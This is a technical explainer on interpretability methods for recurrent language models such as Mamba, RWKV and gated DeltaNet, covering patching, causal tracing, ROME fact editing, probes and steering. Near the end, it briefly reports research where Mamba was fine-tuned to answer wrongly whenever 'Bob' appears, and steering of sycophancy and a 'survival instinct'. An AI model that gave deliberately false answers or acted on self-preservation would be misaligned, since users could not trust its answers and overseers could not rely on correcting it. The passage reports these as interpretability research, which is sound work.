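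The product of the $A_t$ terms has no counterpart in ordinary attention. Since $A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$, the product equals $\exp\big((\Delta_{k+1} + \dots + \Delta_q)A\big)$, so the weight between two tokens depends on the step size of every token after the first, up to and including the second. In a transformer layer, the raw score between two tokens depends only on one token's query and the other's key, and other tokens affect the weight only through the softmax normalization.

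Mamba-2, which Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, introduced, comes closer to attention. It groups channels into heads, typically of 64 or 128, and all channels in a head share a single decay number $a_t$. The head then has one matrix,

$$\alpha_{q,k} = (a_q a_{q-1} \cdots a_{k+1})\; C_q^{\top} B_k,$$

which is attention without the softmax, multiplied by a decay. Dao and Gu also prove that, in both versions of Mamba, every block of the matrix on or below the diagonal has rank at most $N$. In practical terms, whatever later tokens receive through the recurrence from the first hundred tokens, or the first thousand, passes through $N$ numbers per channel. An ordinary attention table has no such limit.

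### What the matrix leaves out

The matrix relates the recurrence's inputs to its outputs, but the recurrence is only part of the layer. The convolution comes first, so $x_k$ already combines information from up to four tokens. Column $k$ therefore describes a position in the recurrence rather than the influence of one token. Setting its entries to zero would leave some of token $k$'s influence in the next three columns, which makes it harder to cut the flow of information between tokens.

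The gate comes after the recurrence. If $\mathrm{SiLU}(z_q)$ is near zero in some channel, almost nothing that the channel reads from the state reaches the residual stream, however large its weights are. To account for the gate, Ali and colleagues' method for attributing a model's predictions to parts of its input takes gradients at the layer's output instead of at the matrix.

The third omission matters most for interventions. Because $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the input, the matrix is exact for the prompt that produced it but cannot be used to predict what happens when $x_k$ changes. If a researcher changes $x_k$ and freezes every step size, $B_t$ and $C_t$ at its original value, the output changes by exactly $\alpha_{q,k}$ times the change in $x_k$. If the layer recomputes them, as in ordinary activation patching, the $\alpha$ values change too.

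Attention weights also change with the prompt, but this dependence matters more in Mamba. Gu and Dao tested its effect on selective copying, a task in which a model must reproduce the relevant tokens in a sequence and ignore the irrelevant ones between them. A recurrent layer reached 18.3% accuracy with fixed parameters and 97.0% with input-dependent ones. Inside the full Mamba block, the figures were 56.4% and 99.8%. An analysis that takes the input-dependent parameters as given leaves out the computation that determines what the layer remembers.

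### An example with three tokens

Take one channel whose state is a single number, with $A = 0.5$ and $B = C = 1$ at every token, and no direct term. The inputs are 4, 2 and 1:

$$h_1 = 4, \qquad h_2 = 0.5 \times 4 + 2 = 4, \qquad h_3 = 0.5 \times 4 + 1 = 3.$$

The third row of the implicit attention matrix is (0.25, 0.5, 1), so the three tokens contribute $0.25 \times 4 = 1$, $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ and $1 \times 1 = 1$ to the third output. These contributions add up to 3.

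Suppose a corrupted prompt raises the first input to 8. The second state becomes 6 and the third output becomes 4. Keeping the original inputs and setting the second state to 6 also gives a third output of 4. But raising the second input from 2 to 4 would have produced the same state and output. The patch therefore shows that changing the state from 4 to 6 affects the output, but not which token caused that change.

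Adding later tokens would not help. In a fourth row, the first two weights would be 0.125 and 0.25, again in a ratio of one to two. A rank of one here means that every token after the second receives the first two inputs in this same mixture. A real channel's state has several numbers that decay at different rates, so it holds several mixtures of the same tokens, but swapping the whole state still swaps all of them together.

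An intervention on $A$ shows a different problem. Lowering $A$ from 0.5 to 0.25 at token 2 alone gives

$$h_2 = 0.25 \times 4 + 2 = 3, \qquad h_3 = 0.5 \times 3 + 1 = 2.5.$$

Patching at token 2 has reduced token 1's contribution from 1 to 0.5 and left those of tokens 2 and 3 unchanged. The lost half unit was therefore information about token 1, even though the patch was applied at token 2.

In Mamba the two effects usually occur together, because $\Delta_t$ controls both the decay and the write. Doubling the step size at token 2 lowers $A_2$ from 0.5 to 0.25 and, if nothing else changes, raises $B_2$ from 1 to 2. The second state is then $0.25 \times 4 + 2 \times 2 = 5$ and the third output is 3.5. The output rises by 0.5 because token 2 contributes 1 more and token 1 contributes 0.5 less.

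### The sites and what a patch replaces

One can intervene at each step in the layer. Except in the first row, the table's third column covers only effects within the same layer, because any change that reaches a token's residual vector can spread to later tokens through higher layers.

| Site | What a patch at token $t$ replaces | Where the change goes |
|---|---|---|
| Residual vector $r_t$ | Everything the layers so far have computed for the token | All higher layers |
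| Convolution input $a_t$ | The token's own entry into the main branch | Recurrence inputs at $t$ to $t+3$, then the state |
| Recurrence input $x_t$ | A mixture of up to four tokens | The state from $t$ onwards, and the output at $t$ |
| State $h_t$ | Everything the recurrence retains from tokens 1 to $t$ | Outputs at $t$ and all later tokens |
| Recurrence output $y_t$ | What the token reads from the state, plus the direct term | Token $t$ only |
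| Gate $z_t$ | The values that scale $y_t$ | Token $t$ only |
| Layer output $o_t$ | The layer's whole addition to the residual vector | Token $t$ only |

Patching the **residual vector** works as it does in a transformer. It does not alter the states of the layers below, which have already passed on what they computed about the token. Edges between layers can also be patched as in a transformer. To change what layer $j$ receives from layer $i$, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso subtract layer $i$'s output from layer $j$'s input and add layer $i$'s output from a corrupted run. They apply the change to a copy of the residual vector that only layer $j$ reads, because changing the original would also affect all the layers above.

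Both routes between tokens start at the **convolution input**, so patching it at every position replaces everything the layer moves from token to token, while the gate still receives its original input. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso use this to test whether a task needs a given layer to move information. One limitation they note is that the patch leaves in place whatever the layer moves in the same way on both prompts. The convolution is a sum of four terms, one for each relative position, and patching these separately gives a finer test.

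**Recurrence input.** In the original Mamba, the layer computes $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the recurrence input $x_t$, so patching $x_t$ changes the content written to the state, how much earlier content survives, and what the layer reads from the state at that token. Mamba-2 (Dao and Gu) computes all three from the layer's input, in parallel with $x_t$, so patching $x_t$ alone changes only the content written. The patch therefore isolates the effect of content better in Mamba-2 than in Mamba, and results at this site are not directly comparable between the two.

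A Mamba layer carries information from earlier tokens in its recurrent state $h_t$ and in its convolution, which stores its inputs from the last three tokens. Those inputs enter the recurrence at the next three tokens. To make a layer continue as if it had processed another prompt, a researcher has to replace both $h_t$ and the stored inputs. Doing this in every recurrent layer would transfer the model's whole memory. Later experiments on hybrid models start from this procedure.

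In practice, the states are also unavailable to copy in Gu and Dao's fast implementation, which computes them in a small, fast part of the chip's memory and writes only the outputs back to main memory. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used the MambaLens library, which exposes the internal values. The code in Dao and Gu's Mamba-2 paper accepts a starting state and returns a final one, so a researcher can also split the prompt in two and change the state between the two parts.

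Because the state is a sum, a researcher can also remove one term without changing the others. Subtracting position $k$'s term from $h_t$ removes it from the state at position $t$ and every later position. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) instead sets single entries $\alpha_{q,k}$ to zero, which removes the term only at position $q$. Neither intervention undoes position $k$'s effect on other activations, such as the later recurrence inputs that the convolution computes partly from position $k$.

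**Recurrence output.** Sharma and colleagues patch the residual vector, the recurrence output, the gate and the layer output. They call all four "states", but none is the recurrent state. Restoring the recurrence output at the subject's last token leaves the corrupted content in that layer's recurrent state, which still affects the layer's output at later tokens. A weak effect at this site therefore does not show that the recurrent state is unimportant there.

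**Gate and layer output.** Because the layer multiplies the recurrence output by the gate, the effects of patching them separately need not add up to the effect of patching the layer output. Suppose that in one channel the recurrence output is 2 and the gate (after SiLU) is 3 in the clean run, and both are 1 in the corrupted run. Their product is 6 when clean and 1 when corrupted. Restoring only the recurrence output raises the product to 2, and restoring only the gate raises it to 3. These are gains of 1 and 2 out of a total of 5. The remaining 2 appear only when both are restored, so small effects from separate patches don't rule out a large joint effect.

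### RWKV

RWKV is a family of recurrent language models whose state update has changed between versions. Gu and Dao describe the central operation of the 2023 version as a ratio of two linear recurrences with fixed parameters. The numerator adds up weighted values and the denominator adds up the weights, so each token's share depends on the weights of all the others, as it does after a softmax. Removing one token means taking its term out of both sums. In return, a patch at one token can't change how fast earlier content fades, because the decay is fixed. This guarantee disappears in RWKV-6, which, according to Yang and colleagues, makes the decay depend on the input. They give the update in RWKV-7 as

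$$\mathbf{S}_t = \mathbf{S}_{t-1}\big(\mathrm{diag}(\mathbf{d}_t) - \mathbf{a}_t\mathbf{b}_t^{\top}\big) + \mathbf{v}_t\mathbf{k}_t^{\top},$$

where the state $\mathbf{S}_t$ is a matrix. The first part of the bracket makes each column of the state fade at its own rate. The second lets a token remove or redirect a chosen part of what is stored. The state is still a sum with one term per position, but each term now passes through a product of full matrices, so its coordinates mix on the way. In Mamba they only shrink.

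### Gated DeltaNet

Gated DeltaNet, which Yang and colleagues introduced, makes a similar change in a more structured way. Its state is a matrix that stores values under keys, and reading it with a query $\mathbf{q}_t$ gives the output $\mathbf{S}_t\mathbf{q}_t$. In this notation, Mamba-2 and gated DeltaNet update the state as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Mamba-2:}\quad \mathbf{S}_t &= \alpha_t\mathbf{S}_{t-1} + \mathbf{v}_t\mathbf{k}_t^{\top},\\
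\text{gated DeltaNet:}\quad \mathbf{S}_t &= \alpha_t\mathbf{S}_{t-1}(\mathbf{I} - \beta_t\mathbf{k}_t\mathbf{k}_t^{\top}) + \beta_t\mathbf{v}_t\mathbf{k}_t^{\top}.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the decay, a single number between 0 and 1. The extra bracket erases some of what the state holds under the current key before the layer writes the new value, and $\beta_t$ sets how strong the replacement is. Suppose token 1 stores the value 5 under some key of length one, token 2 stores 3 under the same key, and nothing decays. When read with that key, Mamba-2 returns 8 because it adds the two values. Gated DeltaNet with $\beta = 1$ returns 3 because token 2 has overwritten token 1.

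Since $\alpha_t$, $\beta_t$ and the keys depend only on the layer's input, the state still unrolls into a sum over positions:

$$\mathbf{S}_T = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \beta_i\mathbf{v}_i\mathbf{k}_i^{\top}\prod_{j=i+1}^{T}\alpha_j\big(\mathbf{I} - \beta_j\mathbf{k}_j\mathbf{k}_j^{\top}\big).$$

Each later token now removes the part of an earlier term that lies along the later token's key. In the example, token 1 contributes 0 to this sum and token 2 contributes 3.

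The same state can also be split a second way. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, describe each write as the target value minus the value the model currently reads from memory. Counted this way, token 1 added 5 and token 2 added $3 - 5 = -2$. Both splits are exact and add up to 3, but token 1 contributes only in the second. The first split predicts the effect of changing token 1's value. If that value is 7 instead of 5, the answer is still 3. Yang and colleagues' training algorithm uses terms of the second kind, so a researcher who reads contributions off its intermediate values could credit a token that later tokens have overwritten.

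Erasure also affects how to interpret a failed patch. In Mamba, a change to the state fades at a rate set by the decay, whereas in gated DeltaNet a single later token with a matching key can delete it. If patching the state at the subject doesn't change the answer, the state may have held nothing relevant, or a later token may have overwritten it.

The update rule strongly affects what is left in the state to patch. Yang and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters and tested whether they could recall a passkey hidden in 8,000 tokens of repetitive text. Gated DeltaNet recalled it 91.8% of the time, and DeltaNet, an earlier version without the decay, 98.8%. Mamba-2 recalled it 30.4% of the time, and Yang and colleagues attribute this low score to its decay removing old content too quickly. When a number was hidden in 4,000 tokens of real essays, DeltaNet's score fell to 18.6%,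 compared with 56.2% for Mamba-2 and 92.2% for gated DeltaNet. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that DeltaNet has no decay to clear its state, so the state fills up and the stored items become impossible to tell apart.

Outside its recurrence, a gated DeltaNet model is more like a transformer than Mamba is. Its recurrent layers alternate with MLPs, so a researcher can patch the two separately, as in a transformer. But the queries, keys and values each pass through a short convolution, so the recurrence's input at each position still mixes information from neighbouring tokens.

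Newer designs change the sum again. Gated DeltaNet-2 replaces gated DeltaNet's single gate $\beta_t$ with separate gates for erasing and writing, and its decay varies across the coordinates of the key. Its gates still depend only on the layer's input, so the sum over positions still holds. In Mamba-3, as Hatamizadeh and colleagues write its update, each token enters the state twice, once at its own step and once at the next. A patch to the state right after a token therefore misses that token's second write.

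## Tracing factual recall in Mamba, 2024

In April 2024, four months after Gu and Dao introduced Mamba, Sharma and colleagues ran causal tracing on it. They said nobody had yet checked whether a recurrent language model recalls facts at particular tokens and layers, as GPT-2 XL does. They found that Mamba does, at the same early and late sites. But no component they tested in Mamba behaves like GPT's MLPs, which act at the early site but not the late one.

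### Models, facts and corruption

Sharma and colleagues traced factual recall in Mamba-2.8b, the largest Mamba model then available, and repeated the tracing in Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of about the same size. Mamba's layers are smaller, so Mamba-2.8b has 64 layers to Pythia-2.8b's 32.

They sampled 400 facts from RELATIONS, a dataset of subject-answer pairs grouped by relation. The facts covered six relations: the city a place is in, the capital of a country, a person's occupation, the sport an athlete plays, the city where a company has its headquarters, and the company that makes a product. For each fact's corrupted run, they used a second subject, picked at random from those in the same relation with a different answer.

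Sharma and colleagues swapped subjects instead of adding noise, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) recommended. Adding noise can push a model into states that no real text would produce. This risk is arguably greater in Mamba than in a transformer, because a noisy vector can also change the step size, which affects how much of the recurrent state is kept.

Swapping subjects also limits what the tracing can show, because both prompts contain the same words for the relation, such as "professionally played". The tracing can show where the model processes the subject, but not where it processes the relation.

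The researchers restored residual vectors one layer at a time. For the recurrence output, the gate and the layer output, they restored a window of ten layers around each layer. They did the same for the MLP and attention outputs in Pythia, where restoring a single layer showed almost no pattern. The window blurs the location of an effect by several layers. It also covers almost a third of Pythia's layers but less than a sixth of Mamba's, which could account for part of any difference in effect size between the two models.

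### Effects at the early and late sites

| Activation restored | Early site (subject's last token) | Late site (prompt's last token) |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba: residual vector | Strong | Strong |
| Mamba: layer output | Strong | Strong |
| Mamba: recurrence output | Weak | Strong |
| Mamba: gate | Very weak | Even weaker |
| Pythia: MLP output | Strong | Weak |

The map for Mamba's residual vectors looks much like the one for GPT. The late site is expected, as it was for GPT, but the early site could have been missing. Mamba might have spread information about the subject over several tokens, or carried it forward in the recurrent state without giving the subject's last token a special role. In either case, restoring one vector at that token would have had little effect.

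The map for the layer output is almost the same as the map for the residual vectors. The recurrence output has a strong effect only at the late site, like attention in GPT. The gate processes each token separately, as an MLP does, so if Mamba divided recall among its components as GPT does, the gate would be the most likely component to have a strong effect only at the early site. Its effect is larger there than at the late site, but very weak at both. Sharma and colleagues therefore ask which parameters in Mamba are responsible for recalling the fact.

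The division between MLPs and attention is not always clear in transformers either. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) re-examined Meng and colleagues' tracing and found that the division was missing for many facts and also from the averages. The contrast between Mamba and Pythia is better evidence of a real difference, because both models were tested on the same facts with the same kind of corruption.

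### Severing one component's path

To look for the missing component in another way, Sharma and colleagues adapted the path-cutting test that Meng and colleagues had used on GPT. For the recurrence output at the subject's last token, it works as follows:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and store the recurrence output at that token in every layer.
2. Run the corrupted prompt again, but restore the clean residual vector at that token after a chosen layer.
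3. In the same run, hold the recurrence output at that token at its stored, corrupted values in all layers.
4. Measure the indirect effect and compare it with the effect of restoring the vector without step 3.

If the effect shrinks, the restored vector depended on the recurrence output in later layers to bring back the answer. The researchers repeated the test with the gate and the layer output, and again at the prompt's last token, on 400 randomly sampled facts. Holding the layer output corrupted also blocks the effects of the gate and the recurrence output, since the layer computes its output from their product.

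In the baseline, with nothing severed, restoring the residual vector at the subject's last token has a strong effect up to about layer 46 and almost none after that. At the prompt's last token, the effect jumps to 1.0, full restoration, just after layer 46. So the information about the subject seems to reach the end of the prompt at around this depth. Restoring the subject's vector any later doesn't help because its information has already passed to the later tokens. A separate experiment that blocked information leaving the subject also pointed to layers 43 to 48. The shift from the subject to the end of the prompt is sharper in Mamba than in Pythia.

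At the subject's last token, severing any of the three components clearly reduced the effect of vectors restored before about layer 27. Severing the layer output reduced it most, followed by the gate and then the recurrence output. Vectors restored later seem to need little further processing at their own token. If so, the subject's vector is ready by about layer 28, and the model uses it at the end of the prompt almost twenty layers later.

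Severing the layer output or the recurrence output at the prompt's last token reduced the effect in layers 47 to 50. The model therefore has to process the information for a few layers after it arrives before it can give the answer.

The size of these reductions depends partly on the corruption. When Pelé replaces Michael Jordan, the stored values come from the run on the Pelé prompt. Holding the layer output at those values removes what the later layers would have added about Jordan and adds what they produced for Pelé, which may favour "soccer". With random noise, the stored values would be less likely to favour one particular wrong answer.

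### Why restoring and severing disagree

Restoring the recurrence output alone at the early site had little effect, but severing it there caused substantial damage. The same was true of the gate. A likely reason is that a Mamba layer multiplies the recurrence output by the gate.

In the earlier example, the recurrence output is 2 and the gate is 3 in the clean run, and both are 1 in the corrupted run. Restoring only the recurrence output gains 1 out of a total of 5, and restoring only the gate gains 2. Severing starts from the clean product of 6. Corrupting the recurrence output lowers it to 3, a loss of 3, and corrupting the gate lowers it to 2, a loss of 4. Both components therefore look more important when severed than when restored, and the gate matters more than the recurrence output in both tests.

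If the layer added the two values instead, as a transformer adds the outputs of attention and the MLP, restoring a component would gain exactly as much as severing it loses. The missing early-site component may therefore result from how Mamba combines its two branches. Both branches could contribute to recall at the subject even if neither can restore the answer alone.

Qwen transformers show the opposite mismatch, with early attention that looks important when restored but not when severed. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Choe and colleagues found that severing the attention layer where the effect was most concentrated reduced recovery by only 8%, compared with 84% for the MLPs. They attribute this to information taking other routes when one attention layer is blocked. Using only one of the tests would have given a misleading picture of one of these models, because severing can miss a component that has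 substitutes and restoring can miss one that needs a partner.

### The output projection as a candidate

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the early-site role belongs to the output projection, the matrix $W_o$ that turns the product of the recurrence output and the gate into the layer output. To isolate its contribution, they subtracted the other two indirect effects from that of the layer output:

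$$\mathrm{IE}_{o} - (\mathrm{IE}_{s} + \mathrm{IE}_{g}),$$

where $o$ is the layer output, $s$ the recurrence output and $g$ the gate. The strong effect at the late site disappeared, and a strong effect at the early site remained. They take this as confirmation that $W_o$ mediates recall there.

The subtraction can't show this because it is valid only if the separate effects of the recurrence output and the gate add up to their joint effect. They don't in the example above, where the subtraction leaves 2 even though there is no output projection. $W_o$ is the same matrix in the clean and corrupted runs, so it has no clean value to restore. The remainder may be only the extra effect that the recurrence output and the gate have together.

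Edits of stored facts worked best when they changed $W_o$, which is further evidence that the model stores facts there. But a matrix can be a good place to insert a new fact even if the model stored the old one elsewhere.

### Processing a token or moving information

Sharma and colleagues treat Mamba's convolution and recurrence together as its counterpart to attention, because both bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. For the most part, the severing test doesn't measure whether the subject's last token needs information from earlier tokens.

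The patch restores one token's vector, and all earlier tokens still come from the corrupted prompt, so the layer reads from the same corrupted earlier state whether or not the recurrence output is severed. Severing removes the restored vector's own effect on the recurrence output at its position, including its control over what the layer keeps in the state and reads from it. The result shows that the main branch helps process the subject's last token, a job usually attributed to MLPs in transformers.

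Severing the recurrence output does not stop later tokens from reading the subject either, because the restored vector still enters the recurrent state.

These experiments support the assumption that each activation vector belongs to one token, at least in Mamba's residual stream. Replacing a single residual vector produced a map as clear as those for transformers, and sharper in one respect. The experiments did not test the recurrent state, where the assumption fails.

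The assumption that separate modules handle storage and movement does not hold for Mamba. The layer output matters at both the early and late sites, the recurrence output helps with early processing as well as late movement, and the gate multiplies the recurrence output before it reaches the residual stream. Sharma and colleagues conclude that Mamba divides early-site recall among its groups of parameters less cleanly than transformers do. But they find a clean division by depth, with the early and middle layers working on the subject and the later layers on the end of the prompt.

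### Does reading from left to right force early recall?

Since two such different architectures recall facts at the same position, Sharma and colleagues speculate that the training task is responsible. A model that reads from left to right cannot recognise Michael Jordan at "Michael", because many names begin that way. The end of the subject, "Jordan", is the first point where it can recognise him, and later tokens can then use the result. The researchers expect other architectures trained to predict the next token to recall facts at the same position.

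The token position that matters most for factual recall seems to depend less on the architecture than the module does. Choe and colleagues compared 17 transformers and found that the subject's last token was important in the early layers of every family they studied, while the module with the largest effect varied. The same position is important in Mamba, which has no separate modules to compare.

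The evidence for recurrent models comes from one architecture at one size, Mamba-2.8b. It was trained on the same text dataset as Pythia-2.8b, the Pile. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves open whether the localisation comes from the reading order or from the way English text presents facts. Texts often name a subject and then say something about it, and a model could learn to prepare for this whatever its reading order.

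A high indirect effect at the early site shows only that the restored vector distinguishes Jordan from Pelé in a way that later layers can use. The vector might already contain "basketball", or it might contain only Jordan's identity, with later layers looking up the sport. Restoring it would bring back the answer in both cases. On their project page, Sharma and colleagues take the early site as a sign that the model stores the fact in those vectors, but the indirect effect can't distinguish storing the fact from passing on the identity that later layers use to look it up.

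Severing shows that the model needs further computation at the subject's last token until about layer 27, but that computation could be retrieving facts about Jordan or just combining "Michael" and "Jordan" into one person. The linear decoding experiment is more direct evidence of retrieval. For some relations, though fewer than half of those tested, a linear function of the subject's vector gave the right answer more than half the time.

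### A test without left-to-right reading

If reading order forces recall at the end of the subject, a model without a fixed reading order might recall facts elsewhere. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) traced facts in masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. These models generate an answer by starting with masks and replacing them over several steps. At "Michael", the model can already use "Jordan", so recall doesn't have to happen at the end of the name.

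Park and Jo compared LLaDA with LLaMA-3, both with 8 billion parameters, and Dream with Qwen2.5, both with 7 billion. They added noise to the subject, restored activations in windows of layers, and measured how much of the lost probability returned. All four models had an early site at the subject's last token, carried mainly by MLPs in the early to middle layers, and a late site where attention dominated. Knocking out MLPs pointed to the same early site.

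LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, so it could not have inherited its early site from another model. Its result is therefore strong evidence against the idea that early recall requires left-to-right processing. Dream's result is weaker evidence because its training started from Qwen2.5's weights, and it could have inherited its early site from them.

Reading order may still make recall more concentrated. The early peaks were weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even when Park and Jo compared facts that both models in a pair predicted with similar confidence, so lower confidence doesn't fully explain the difference. However, LLaDA and LLaMA-3 differ in more than reading order. The results are consistent with a version of the conjecture in which left-to-right reading sharpens the early site, but they don't test it in recurrent models, because all four models are transformers.

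### No replication in newer recurrent models

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of this causal tracing on Mamba-2, RWKV or gated DeltaNet. Sharma and colleagues cite Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), who applied several interpretability methods developed for transformers to Mamba and RWKV but did not examine where these models recall facts. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) examines how hybrid models with gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 layers retrieve information from the prompt, not how they recall facts.

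In the closest later test, Endy and colleagues blocked the subject's influence on the prompt's last token in several sizes of Mamba and Mamba-2, and in Falcon-Mamba. In all of them, blocking it did the most consistent damage in the later middle layers. This supports the finding that the subject's information reaches the end of the prompt late, and extends it to more models. The test does not show which component builds the subject's vector, and Endy and colleagues note that their method cannot explain operations within a single token, such as gating.

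Gated DeltaNet would be particularly useful for a replication because its recurrent layers alternate with MLPs. If its MLPs had a strong effect only at the early site, the likely reason Mamba has no such component would be that it merges two modules into one block. If they did not, the recurrence would be the more likely reason.

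## Editing facts and steering Mamba

Causal tracing did not establish where Mamba stores its facts. If a particular weight matrix holds a fact, rewriting that matrix should change the fact. Sharma and colleagues tried this on Mamba-2.8b with ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues built for GPT.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

ROME treats a weight matrix $W$ as a memory that maps an input vector, the key $k$, to an output vector, the value $Wk$. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) describes the first matrix in a transformer's MLP as producing the key and the second as retrieving the value.

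To make a model complete "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "England" instead of "France", ROME first runs the prompt. It uses the vector that enters the MLP's second matrix at the subject's last token as the key. It then uses gradient descent to find a value that makes the model answer "England" when substituted for the matrix's output at that token. The search is also meant to keep unrelated answers, such as Joe Biden's country, unchanged.

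The last step changes the matrix so that it returns the new value $v$ for the key $k$. In the simplified form given in *CaseEdit* (2025), the new matrix is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}.$$

The added matrix has rank one, so all its outputs are multiples of a single vector, $v - Wk$. Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$, while the outputs for other keys change according to how much those keys overlap with $k$. For example, let $W$ be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, $k = (1, 1)$ and $v = (3, 1)$. The edited matrix returns (3, 1) for $k$. It still returns (1, −1) for the key (1, −1), which is at right angles to $k$, but it returns (2, 0) instead of (1, 0) for the key (1, 0). An edit to Macron can therefore also change the outputs for subjects with similar keys. The full method limits this by using statistics on how keys vary across a large body of text.

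### Editing three matrices in Mamba

Mamba has no MLP, so Sharma and colleagues tried editing three projection matrices in each layer: $W_a$, which feeds the main branch, $W_g$, which feeds the gate, and the output projection $W_o$.

They inserted the first 2,000 false facts from CounterFact, a dataset of about 22,000 such edits, and measured efficacy, generalization and specificity. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the inserted answer a higher probability than the true one on the original prompt. Generalization applies the same comparison to paraphrases. Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects on which the true answer still has a higher probability than the inserted one. Efficacy is a fairly low bar, since an edit can pass when the inserted answer has a probability of 2% and the true one has 1%.

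The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low value on any of them reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. An edit method with 100% efficacy, 90% generalization and 30% specificity would score 55%, compared with an ordinary average of 73%.

Edits to all three matrices scored high overall across a range of early to middle layers. Edits to $W_o$ worked best, generalizing better than the others with competitive specificity. Edits to $W_a$ generalized poorly in early layers. For $W_g$, efficacy and generalization dropped suddenly at some middle layers, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that the gate may be unreliable there. One possible reason is that the gate multiplies the recurrence output, so changing it has little effect in channels where that output is close to zero.

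For edits to $W_g$ and $W_o$, generalization and the overall score fell after about layer 43. This is close to the depth where the tracing experiments showed information about the subject moving to the end of the prompt. An edit at the subject's last token has to take effect before that information moves. The drop is therefore good evidence of when information about the subject reaches later tokens, but little evidence of where the model stored the fact.

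### Whether successful edits show where facts are stored

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will work. They traced 652 facts through the MLPs of GPT-J and used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers. They measured how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability each edit achieved.

The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of its edit was close to zero in most layers and −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Causal tracing located many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method usually edit.

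These edits worked at almost every layer, which makes the numbers harder to interpret. Average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. This left little variation between facts for tracing to predict, and the last layer probably accounts for much of the 94.7%. However, Hase and colleagues report that the result held for other editing methods, success measures, models and datasets. They also tested an editing task closer to tracing, in which the edit has to restore the correct answer despite noise on the subject. Tracing effects were related to success on this task, but the choice of layer still mattered much more.

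The Mamba results mostly support the objection. Edits worked in three different matrices and at many layers, so a successful edit doesn't show where the model stored the fact. The gate is the clearest example, because restoring it during tracing had very little effect, yet changing its input matrix could insert a new fact.

On average, editing and tracing partly agree. In tracing, the layer output had the strongest effect of the three components at the subject's last token, and $W_o$ was the best matrix to edit. But $W_o$ might be easier to edit regardless of where the fact is stored, because it writes directly to the residual stream. Its keys are also twice as long as those of the other matrices, which may make similar subjects easier to separate.

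Averages also can't resolve the objection, because it concerns individual facts. Sharma and colleagues traced facts from RELATIONS, edited facts from CounterFact, and reported averages for both. Testing whether a layer with a strong tracing effect for Macron is a better place to edit the fact about Macron would require tracing and editing the same facts.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, suggest why edits succeed so widely. They tried to make a 7-billion-parameter transformer more truthful by changing the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With a simple intervention, heads selected by linear probes worked much better than random ones. When they optimised the intervention for each set of heads, the random heads often worked just as well. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were as effective, and none of them had high probing accuracy.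 ROME also optimises the value it inserts, so a successful edit may show only that a location can influence the answer.

### Reading facts out with a linear function

Sharma and colleagues also tested what form a fact takes in the subject's vector. For each relation, such as a country's capital, they replaced the model's later computation with a linear function:

$$F(\mathbf{s}, r) \approx \beta J\mathbf{s} + b.$$

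Here $\mathbf{s}$ is the vector at the subject's last token, $r$ is the relation, and $F$ is the computation that maps $\mathbf{s}$ and $r$ to the answer. The matrix $J$ is the average derivative of $F$ with respect to $\mathbf{s}$ over five example facts, $b$ is the average remainder, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. The values of $\beta$, the rank of $J$ and the layer from which to take $\mathbf{s}$ were chosen by a search.

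Faithfulness is the share of facts for which the linear function gives the right answer. It was above 50% for 10 of 26 factual relations in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia, a difference too small to distinguish the two architectures. In both models, the method failed on relations with many possible answers.

For the relations where one fixed linear function works, the subject's vector already contains the answer in a form that the function can extract. Mamba seems to retrieve these facts before using them at the end of the prompt, as transformers do. The other relations are harder to interpret. The model may read those facts out nonlinearly or retrieve them later, or five examples may be too few to estimate a function with many possible outputs.

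A model may not use information in its answer even when a linear probe can read that information from its activations. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) fine-tuned Mamba-2.8b to answer incorrectly when a prompt contained the name "Bob" and correctly when it contained "Alice". They trained linear probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". A logistic regression probe separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.76 in Mamba and 0.69 in a similar transformer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe could therefore often read the correct answer from Mamba's activations even when the model had been fine-tuned to give the wrong one.

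### Steering through the residual stream

Steering tests whether a direction in the activations affects behaviour by adding it while the model runs. Paulo and colleagues used contrastive activation addition, which starts from pairs of prompts containing the same multiple-choice question. One prompt ends with the answer that shows a certain behaviour, and the other ends with the opposite answer. The steering vector at a layer is the difference between the average residual vectors at the answer letter:

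$$u = \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{behaviour}] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{opposite}].$$

The researcher multiplies $u$ by a number, usually between −3 and 3, and adds it to the residual stream.

The steering experiments covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. They compared Mamba-2.8b with BTLM-3b, a transformer trained on the same text, and compared a 7-billion-parameter RWKV-5 model with Llama-2-7b-chat. The largest change in a behaviour's probability was 0.15 in Mamba, for expressing a survival instinct, and 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination. Steering had little or no effect on several behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. RWKV-5 generally responded less than Llama but more consistently across layers.

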